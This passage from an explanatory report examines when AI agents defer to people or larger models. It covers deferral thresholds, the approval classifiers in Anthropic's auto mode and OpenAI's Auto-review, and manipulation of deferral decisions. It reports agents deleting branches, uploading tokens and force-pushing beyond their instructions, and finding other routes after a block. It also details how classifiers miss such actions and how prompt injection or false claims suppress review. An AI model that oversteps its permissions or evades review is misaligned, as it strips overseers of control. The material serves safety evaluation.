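| Never | 80% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The agent has an 80% chance of success at every point, so a cutoff of 0.875 would send the case to the clerk even after the payment, when handing over costs 11.4 and carrying on costs 8. The earlier formula for a clerk who sometimes errs, q minus the cost ratio, works better if q is the clerk's chance of rescuing the case from the current point. The thresholds at the three points are then 0.835, 0.815 and 0.715, so the agent should hand over at the first two and carry on at the third.

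That formula ignores the option of waiting and handing over later. In the Bayesian framework described earlier, waiting only adds evidence and computing costs, but for an agent that acts on the world it can also reduce what the expert is able to do. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, take this into account. They consider a fixed treatment policy that arrives at a new hospital, where developers have records of clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes but cannot experiment on patients. At each step, their method compares two futures:

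- the model chooses the treatment now, and the deferral rule applies from the next step on;
- the clinician chooses now, at a price c, and the deferral rule applies from the next step on.

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. In the refund example, carrying on costs less than handing over after the payment (8 against 11.4), but handing over costs less after the promise (7.4 against 8). Before the first reply, handing over costs 6.6 and waiting until the next point costs 7.4, so the agent should hand over at once. Joshi and colleagues call such a policy pre-emptive. A rule based only on the immediate effect of the next action might classify a polite reply as harmless and let the agent write it.

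Because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond, the method samples many plausible models of the environment and counts how often deferring is the better choice. If deferring is better in 70 of 100 samples and the operator's threshold is 0.6, the method defers. The operator also sets c, and Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller value in critical care than in the treatment of chronic illness. On synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data in which conditions changed over time, their method gave a better trade-off between outcomes and the number of deferrals. But it needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, which is much harder to build for an agent that browses the web than for a hospital with good records.

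### ReDAct

Systems built on language models usually apply a simpler rule at every step. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. Code then computes an uncertainty score and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

The best-performing score, which the researchers call perplexity, averages the negative log probabilities that the small model gave to the tokens of its action. An action of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores (0.11 + 0.69)/2 = 0.40. The researchers scored the action because the reasoning was less informative. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had marked as sensible or not, three such scores had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the reasoning.

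The researchers set the threshold by running the small model alone on 100 tasks and choosing the value that would have produced an average of five handovers per run. Their baseline handed over steps at random, with a probability meant to give the same number. They tested on 400 ALFWorld tasks and on 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. Each run could last up to 50 steps.

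| Who acts | Success on ALFWorld | Success on MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-80B, random handover to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, handover above the threshold | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the threshold matched GPT-5.2 at a total cost of $16.25, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Random handover, with about the same number of calls, achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement. The remaining 3.8 points are not large compared with the standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. On MiniGrid, the threshold did not match GPT-5.2, but it did slightly better than random handover with about a fifth fewer calls.

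The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the calibration. It uses scores from runs in which the small model made every choice. Once the large model makes some of the choices, the small model faces different situations and its scores change. On ALFWorld, the systems made between 2.7 and 3.7 calls per run instead of five. The shift in scores can't be the only reason, because random handover ignores the scores and also fell short. Successful runs end sooner, which probably explains part of the gap. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest updating the threshold during a warm-up period with handovers switched on.

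### Calibrating reasoning and deferral together

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, avoid the problem by calibrating on runs that include the handovers. Their agent runs on a local device, such as a robot, and can call a larger model in the cloud. One cutoff, applied to a probe on the model's activations, stops the reasoning once the intended action seems settled. Another, applied to the action's perplexity, determines whether the step goes to the cloud.

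The cutoffs must be calibrated together because the length of the reasoning affects the perplexity. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same perplexity cutoff sent 8% of problems to the cloud after full reasoning and 26% after shortened reasoning. Farzaneh and Simeone argue that long reasoning can make a model overconfident in a poor choice, which makes it less likely to hand the problem over. They also note that cutting the reasoning too early can make the model look less certain than it should.

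The calibration has four steps:

1. List candidate pairs of cutoffs, between 20 and 45 in the experiments.
2. Run the agent on complete tasks with each pair, and record its success and the share of steps it hands over.
3. For each pair, test whether the results rule out an average success rate at or below a chosen floor and an average handover rate at or above a chosen cap. The permitted 10% chance of a false certificate is divided among all the pairs.
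4. Among the pairs that pass both tests, use the one with the least reasoning.

In a test on short Python problems, with 154 calibration problems and a floor of 69%, one pair passed by solving 123 problems. The local model alone solved 119 and did not pass.

The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the chosen cutoffs keep the average success rate above the floor and the average handover rate below the cap. It assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. It does not cover individual tasks or steps, so an agent can meet it and still take an irreversible wrong step without asking. The floor may also be low, as it was for questions that required several searches (22%) and simulated household tasks (52%). If no pair of cutoffs passes, the agent reasons at full length and never hands over, so it stays within the cap but has no guarantee about success.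 Shen's procedure for certified thresholds instead defers everything in that case.

The method used 43% fewer reasoning tokens on the search questions and 64% fewer on the household tasks than a calibrated perplexity threshold applied after full reasoning. It solved 71.4% of the Python problems, about the same as the local model alone (71.9%). It used 422 reasoning tokens per problem instead of 1,183, but sent 35% of the problems to the cloud. The token counts exclude the cloud model's reasoning, so they measure savings on the device, not in the whole system.

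### A threshold for 95% agreement

A developer can also set the threshold by how often a small model makes the same choice as a large one, which requires no record of right answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* with a system called AnyS1, which turns written instructions into a program. Code carries out the program's fixed steps, and a large model handles the open-ended ones. Where the program offers a list of options, a 4-billion-parameter model picks one, but if its highest probability falls below the threshold, the large model picks instead.

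The researchers set the threshold by running the large model on 50 development tasks and recording what the small model would have chosen. They chose the lowest threshold above which the two models agreed at least 95% of the time. The table shows results on new tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the large model. The last three columns give success rates, except for WebShop, a simulated online shop, which is scored out of 100.

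| Test | Choices left to the small model | Agreement on those choices | Large model makes every choice | Threshold | Small model makes every choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50% | 92.4% | 96.3 | 95.5 | 40.3 |
| WebShop | 41% | 84.3% | 66.9 | 68.1 | 66.3 |

Agreement fell short of 95% on both. The procedure has no margin for chance, unlike the certified thresholds described earlier. The researchers also measured agreement in runs where the large model made every choice, so the figures leave out situations that the small model's mistakes would create.

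Success on ALFWorld still collapsed without the threshold. With it, the two models disagreed on 3.8 of every 100 choices that the small model made or could have made, compared with 16.0 if the system had handed over the same share of choices at random. Success fell by less than a point, so most of the remaining disagreements did little harm. For example, an agent looking for a mug can often open either of two cupboards first. Agreement is therefore only a rough measure of success, and it misses mistakes that both models make.

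A single threshold for all workflows, fitted on 153 examples from other tasks, was too strict for one workflow and too loose for another. In a customer-service test, it left the small model only 40% of the choices, although the two models agreed on all of them. On WebShop, it left the small model 55% of the choices, and the two models agreed on 80%. Twenty development runs were enough to fit a threshold for each workflow, but with five runs, the share of WebShop choices left to the small model varied from 19% to 75%.

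### Why a warning must come early

On ALFWorld, ReDAct's handovers clustered late in the runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain the further it follows a bad path. Its uncertainty score can therefore correctly indicate that a run is failing but trigger the handover only after most of the damage is done.

In the disputed-orders example, a late warning can cost more than an earlier, less accurate one. Out of 100 cases, 20 go wrong if the agent works alone, for a loss of 800. Suppose one detector identifies all 20 failures, but only after the agent has paid. The clerk reviews 20 cases and rescues four, so the total cost is 100 for the reviews plus 16 × 40 for the remaining failures, or 740. A second detector gives its warning before the first reply, but catches only 15 of the 20 failures and raises 20 false alarms. The clerk reviews 35 cases and rescues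 12, for a total of 175 + 8 × 40 = 495. The second detector therefore saves 305, about five times the 60 saved by the first.

Lin and colleagues therefore ask for an estimate of eventual success at several checkpoints during a run, and require it to be calibrated at each one. An agent that is 20 points too pessimistic at the start and 20 points too optimistic near the end could look well calibrated if those errors were averaged. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, averaging over checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that knew only the step number, which fits the weak mid-task estimates in earlier tests. Late checkpoints are hard to evaluate because few runs reach them without an error. With a 2% error rate per step, about 370 of 1,000 runs would reach step 50 without an earlier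 error.

Developers can overestimate how well an early warning works if they test it on finished runs. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint on robots, analyses 929 runs of a system in which a fast controller sometimes calls a slower, more expensive model. Statistics about the timing of those calls predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.93 when computed after the fact. The AUROC was 0.62 when they used only the information available in time for a warning.

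### Who should choose the moment

Interruptions cost far more when the expert is a person. ReDAct made about 3.6 calls per ALFWorld run and raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. If each call had gone to the shop's clerk at a cost of 5, the calls would have cost 18 per run and prevented an average loss of 0.125 × 40 = 5. ReDAct's calls are worth their cost because its expert is a model, which added less than two cents to the cost of a run. Late handovers were the most expensive because the expert had to read a longer history.

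An outside rule can schedule checks at regular intervals instead of consulting a score at every step. Zhang shows that if errors are equally likely in every situation, the best schedule is a regular one, and no trigger that adapts to the situation can beat it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps, each step it takes after an uncorrected error adds 1 to the loss, and each check adds 5. With a check every k steps, an error lasts k/2 steps on average, so the loss per step is about 5/k + 0.02 × k/2. This is lowest at k = √500, or about 22 steps, which means roughly two checks in a 50-step task. In Zhang's simulations, a trigger that estimated the value of each call had no advantage over a fixed schedule when errors were spread evenly, and its advantage grew as they became more concentrated.

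Zhang's tests in a robot simulator also show that interruptions can lower an agent's success rate. A fast controller working alone succeeded in 58% of runs. Variants in which a slower model rewrote the instructions succeeded in 43% overall, even though the trigger called that model at the points the theory recommended. On a second set of tasks, the rewriting lowered success by 42 points, but a variant that could undo unhelpful rewrites matched the controller alone, with each succeeding in 48 of 100 runs.

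An agent that decides for itself when to ask can use its knowledge of the plan. It can combine four doubts in one message, which costs the shop 5 instead of 20, and send it before the step that commits the shop. But it has to notice the doubts in time, and the single coding agent in Edwards and Schuster's study often asked late. A perplexity threshold, by contrast, doesn't account for whether an action is reversible. An operator can compensate with a fixed list of actions, such as payments above a certain sum, that always go to a person. Neither the ReDAct nor the AnyS1 experiments included an agent that chose for itself when to ask, so they don't show which design does better with the same number of interruptions.

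## What happens when a separate classifier approves a coding agent's actions?

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and many stopped reading them closely. Users could instead turn the prompts off. Auto mode, which Anthropic released that month, hands the approvals to a second model, the classifier. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

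Auto mode is an external deferral policy in which a model replaces the user as the first expert. Most of the actions it should stop come from an agent going further than the user wanted. In past incidents at Anthropic, agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

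### Three tiers and two stages

Fixed rules determine which actions the classifier checks:

1. Tools that only read, and actions that the user has approved in advance, run at once. Auto mode suspends advance approvals broad enough to permit almost anything, such as any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
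3. Everything else goes to the classifier before it runs, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier is a language model with written instructions, and in March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions contain more than twenty default rules about what to block, some exceptions, and guidance on what counts as the user's permission. The classifier uses no numerical threshold. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A second stage runs only if that verdict is "block", and it examines the same material with written reasoning.

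Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees, on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage approves about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage wrongly flags, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions it correctly flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 809 wrong blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. Using the first stage alone would be better only if missing a dangerous action were more than about 780 times as bad as wrongly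 blocking a harmless one. That ratio plays the same role as the cost ratio in Chow's rule, although nobody specifies it as a number. At the same assumed rate, the full system would block 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistakes even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

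### What follows a block

A refusal normally goes to the agent rather than the user, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the obstacle. Claude Code returns control to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. If the refund shop worked this way, the agent would have to rethink a blocked refund, and the clerk would hear about it only after repeated refusals.

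A wrong block therefore usually leads to just one retry. A session with 500 checked actions would have about two wrong blocks, far from either limit. The limits matter more for an agent that keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier would probably make the same decision about the same command, but it could allow a different command that has the same result.

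### What the classifier is allowed to read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent is trying to run. Anthropic's code removes the agent's explanations because they might include arguments that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes the tool outputs because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks those outputs for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

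Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the explanations and outputs. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

One drawback of a separate classifier is that it can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The classifier now receives some facts about the environment that don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site.

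When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction at delegation and the second agent's actions when that agent finishes.

### Permission that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the branch's recorded history. The user did ask for a clean-up, but may have wanted only tidier code. The classifier can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits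 outweighed its drawbacks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness independently. They wrote 128 server and software maintenance requests that made the goal clear but left the target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. The agent made 253 changes in response, and the researchers compared the outcome of each with the verdict they had set as correct.

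Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous changes. One reason is that 36.8% of all the changes were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. Agents often made such edits when the usual command-line tool was missing. On clean-up tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate was 92.9%.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 changes it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which changes were dangerous.

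Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their miss rate and the 17% to the type of task. They made their requests vague on purpose, and ordinary requests are often clearer. An operator whose users give short, loose instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%, but neither study shows how much higher.

### Is the classifier better than a person clicking "approve"?

Anthropic bases its case for making auto mode the default on a comparison with what users do. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

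In the most direct test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier caught 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers caught only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

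The decline over a session is good evidence that constant prompting makes people less attentive. The 13.6% figure is harder to generalize because the testers were working in a test environment, where a destroyed database would not have been theirs. A developer has more reason to read a command that could delete a month of work. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Some of those rejections will be changes of preference, but people seem to review a whole plan more carefully than the fiftieth command.

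The 89% catch rate comes from dangerous commands that the researchers chose, so it does not show whether the classifier overlooks mistakes typical of Claude, the family to which both models belong. The 52 real cases come closer to testing this. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the chosen commands, but 52 cases are too few to confirm the difference.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

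These figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and five of them ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 80 of the manual sessions and 208 of the auto mode ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure, so that he can check each step. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the dangerous work.

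The third piece of evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The overall miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The result on the separate set is better evidence of a general improvement, but Anthropic's account does not give the number of harmless actions the improved classifier blocked, so some of the gain may come from extra strictness.

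All three comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells the product, though outside firms ran the tester study and the attacks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions.

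### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent doing the work has an incentive to treat the boundary as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to consider the boundary.

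| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that get a review | Everything except reads, advance approvals and edits inside the project | Actions that need permission to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
| When it interrupts the agent | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

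OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, adds that the reviewer can look up missing context without changing anything, though it rarely does. Seeing tool outputs solves the problem of the unexplained job name, but also exposes the reviewer to the hostile text that Anthropic removes. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, which then goes through review again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

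The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of boundary-crossing actions that users had also approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users accept, but it is weak evidence of safety because people approve actions so readily. In tests with synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of attacks that used hostile instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional attacks it missed were not serious enough to block.

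The miss rate for overreach was about 10% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic, but OpenAI's figure comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's from real ones, so they can't be used to rank the products. Neither design reviews ordinary work inside the project. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent.

The only published test comparing the two products covers hostile instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model.

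| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if the classifier had no effect, a second run of that size would produce no successes about 13% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence of the models' own resistance, but very weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42. But the attacks were originally optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

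### How often agents stop of their own accord

Even before auto mode, Claude Code could stop to ask its user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic, summarising the study on its blog, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

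The agent stopped most often to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops). Requests for approval before acting made up 11%, so a little under half of the stops gave the user a decision to make. In another 46%, the agent needed something from the user, such as test results, a clearer request or a password.

A sensible deferral rule would make the agent ask more often on harder tasks, but a higher rate doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. If the agent failed on 5% of simple tasks and 30% of complex ones, asking twice as often on the complex ones would not keep pace with the sixfold rise in risk. Anthropic expresses a similar reservation, noting that some questions may be unnecessary or may come from features of the product. The findings also depend on a Claude model's classification of the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

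New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to replace approving actions with watching the agent, which works only while they are there. One engineer in Vorwerck's collection started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five in the morning and finished three sets of changes.

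According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of fewer approval prompts from that of fewer questions. The difference matters because the classifier's typical miss involves something only the user knows, such as whether "clean up the PR" includes rewriting the branch's history, and the agent could settle it by asking.

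## Which design is harder to manipulate?

Anthropic withholds tool outputs and the agent's explanations from its approval classifier because either could mislead it. Other deferral rules face similar risks, since someone often benefits from avoiding or causing a review. Four things can influence the decision to defer: the person who supplies the input, a third party whose text the agent reads, the acting model, and the training process.

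Manipulation can suppress deferral, so that a case that should go to the expert stays with the model. It can also force deferral, sending the expert cases that the model could have handled, and enough of these will overwhelm the expert.

Suppose the refund shop gets a doubtful request with a 30% chance of deserving a refund. Paying it without review costs 28 on average and a review costs 5, so suppressing the review loses the shop 23. Paying a routine request with a 99% chance costs only 0.4 on average without review, so forcing a review loses the shop 4.6. In this example, suppressing one deferral costs the shop as much as forcing five.

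That comparison assumes the clerk has time for every review. A clerk who can check 150 requests a day and receives 400 has to hurry or let customers wait. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and the clerk might similarly let a harmful case through among many harmless ones.

### Who can influence each design

| Source of influence | Likely direction | Self-judged deferral | Probe on activations | External rejector |
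|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person supplying the input | Either | Can make false claims directly to the agent | Can't address the probe, but wording changes the activations | Can move the score through any input that the rejector receives |
| Third party whose text the agent reads | Either | The text enters the context in which the agent decides whether to ask | The text changes the activations | No direct influence if the rejector doesn't receive the text |
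| Acting model | Mostly suppressed, through leniency towards its own actions | Makes the decision | Supplies the signal | Supplies the action, and sometimes an explanation |
| Training | Either | Rewards can teach the agent to ask too rarely or too often | Activations drift away from those that the probe learned from | The agent's behaviour drifts, or the rejector learns from a flawed record |

No study below tested attacks on all three designs using the same task, so the comparison relies on separate experiments and on what information each component receives.

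### Misdirecting a separate rejector

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that small changes to an input can make a rejector send it to the wrong decision-maker, even though the rejector is separate from the acting model. Some attacks were designed only to keep the case away from the best decision-maker, and others to send it to a particular expert, such as one known to be weak. One possible motive they give is that an outside specialist who charges per case could share the fees with the attacker.

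Their defence, SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral), changes the loss that trains the rejector. The rejector gives each decision-maker a score, and the highest score wins. For each decision-maker, the new loss is

[ordinary loss, with all scores divided by ρ] + ν × [largest change in the score gaps].

The score gaps are the differences between that decision-maker's score and the others. The last term measures how far these gaps can move when the input changes by up to a fixed amount. The constant ρ controls how wide a gap the training aims for, and ν controls how heavily it penalizes their movement. As in the two-stage loss given earlier, the cost of each decision-maker's mistakes determines the weight of each part.

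Suppose the clerk's score on a request is 2.0 and the agent's is 1.0, so the request goes to the clerk by a gap of 1.0. If permitted changes to the input can move the gap by up to 1.5, they can lower it to −0.5, and the agent keeps the request. If training reduces the largest movement to 0.6, the gap stays at 0.4 or more, and the request goes to the clerk under every permitted change. With ν = 0.5, the penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.30.

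The consistency guarantee concerns the worst-case deferral loss, which is the loss after the most damaging permitted change to each input. Montreuil and colleagues prove Bayes consistency for a margin-based loss that underlies SARD. They also show that, leaving aside the minimizability gaps, the system's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most the main model's own excess loss plus a constant times the rejector's excess surrogate loss. For example, if the main model's loss is 0.02 above its best and the rejector's surrogate loss reaches its minimum, the system's loss is at most 0.02 above the best. SARD's loss is never smaller than the margin-based one, so a weaker form of the bound applies to SARD.

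The proof requires that, for any input, the family of rejectors includes one whose scores keep their order and stay at least ρ apart under every permitted change. Earlier work found that linear models and neural networks meet this condition. The guarantee is relative to the best worst-case performance, which may be poor.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a model and three simulated experts. The table compares the accuracy of SARD with that of Mao and co-authors' 2023 two-stage loss.

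| Input | 2023 two-stage loss | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Changed to avoid the best decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Changed to reach the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Changed to reach the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Changed to reach the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by 5.8 points and raised it by 32.6 points under the general attack, so it gives higher overall accuracy once about 15% of inputs are under that attack. Few shops would see that large a share, although attackers will tend to choose the most expensive cases.

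SARD gave up less performance on unchanged data in the other two tasks. For house prices, the average error on unchanged data was 0.17 with either method. Under attack, it rose to 0.29 with the ordinary loss and stayed at 0.17 with SARD. For detecting objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 on unchanged images and 39.0 under attack, compared with 44.4 and 9.7 for the ordinary loss.

The theory assumes that the changes mislead only the rejector, and that the model and experts still answer as they would have on the original input. In a jointly trained system, an attacker can affect the model's answer and the deferral decision together. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such systems are vulnerable too, and extends the robust loss and its guarantees to them.

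Both defences cover only changes of a limited size. For a photograph, the limit could be on how much each pixel changes. A customer who writes to the refund shop can add a paragraph claiming that a manager has already promised the money. This isn't a small change in the mathematical sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rejector that reads the message. Cascades of language models have related weaknesses. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can lower a small model's confidence and so cause needless calls to the larger one.

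### When the misleading text is in the agent's own context

When an agent decides for itself whether to defer, text in its context that misleads it about what to do can also mislead it about whether to ask for help. For example, if it believes a false claim that a manager promised a refund, it will approve the refund and see no reason to ask the clerk.

Suppose false claims fool the agent on 10% of requests, and the agent still asks the clerk about one in ten of those. Then 9% of requests end in an unreviewed mistake. If a separate rule that never sees the message decides instead, and it sends four in five of the agent's mistakes to the clerk, the figure falls to 2%.

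*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency thinks this weakness may never be fully fixed. It suggests treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can confuse into misusing its authority.

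*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same channel, so callers could whistle commands. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. By this analogy, a deferral rule is safer if it uses a channel that the customer can't write to. A classifier that reads the customer's message still shares a channel with the customer, even if it runs as a separate model.

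A design with a structural weakness may still fail rarely. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hostile instructions succeeded in about 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models working without a reviewer. But those results don't show how often a false claim about a manager's promise would work, because such a claim contains no instruction.

### How stable is stated confidence?

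An external threshold on stated confidence is only as reliable as the number the model reports. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested whether that number depends on how the operator asks for it. They asked five models with up to 7 billion parameters to express confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0.

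The researchers set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between the formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and choices, and 0.25 between labels and choices. They were low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation.

The models' choices also contradicted their stated confidence. A model with a 90% chance of being right would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 by answering, so it should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. An operator who applies a cutoff to the stated confidence could therefore defer different cases from one who lets the same model choose.

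Remarks irrelevant to the question can also change the number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, added short comments to the prompts of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Comment before the question | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with the model's answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
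| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

The shifts are small, but some would matter near a cutoff. A refund request scored at 0.85 would move to about 0.89 after praise, past the shop's cutoff of 0.875. Asking the models to report their actual probabilities made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues advise against using prompt-sensitive scores to control abstention thresholds. Their correlations compare stated confidence with the model's internal probabilities, which can also be wrong.

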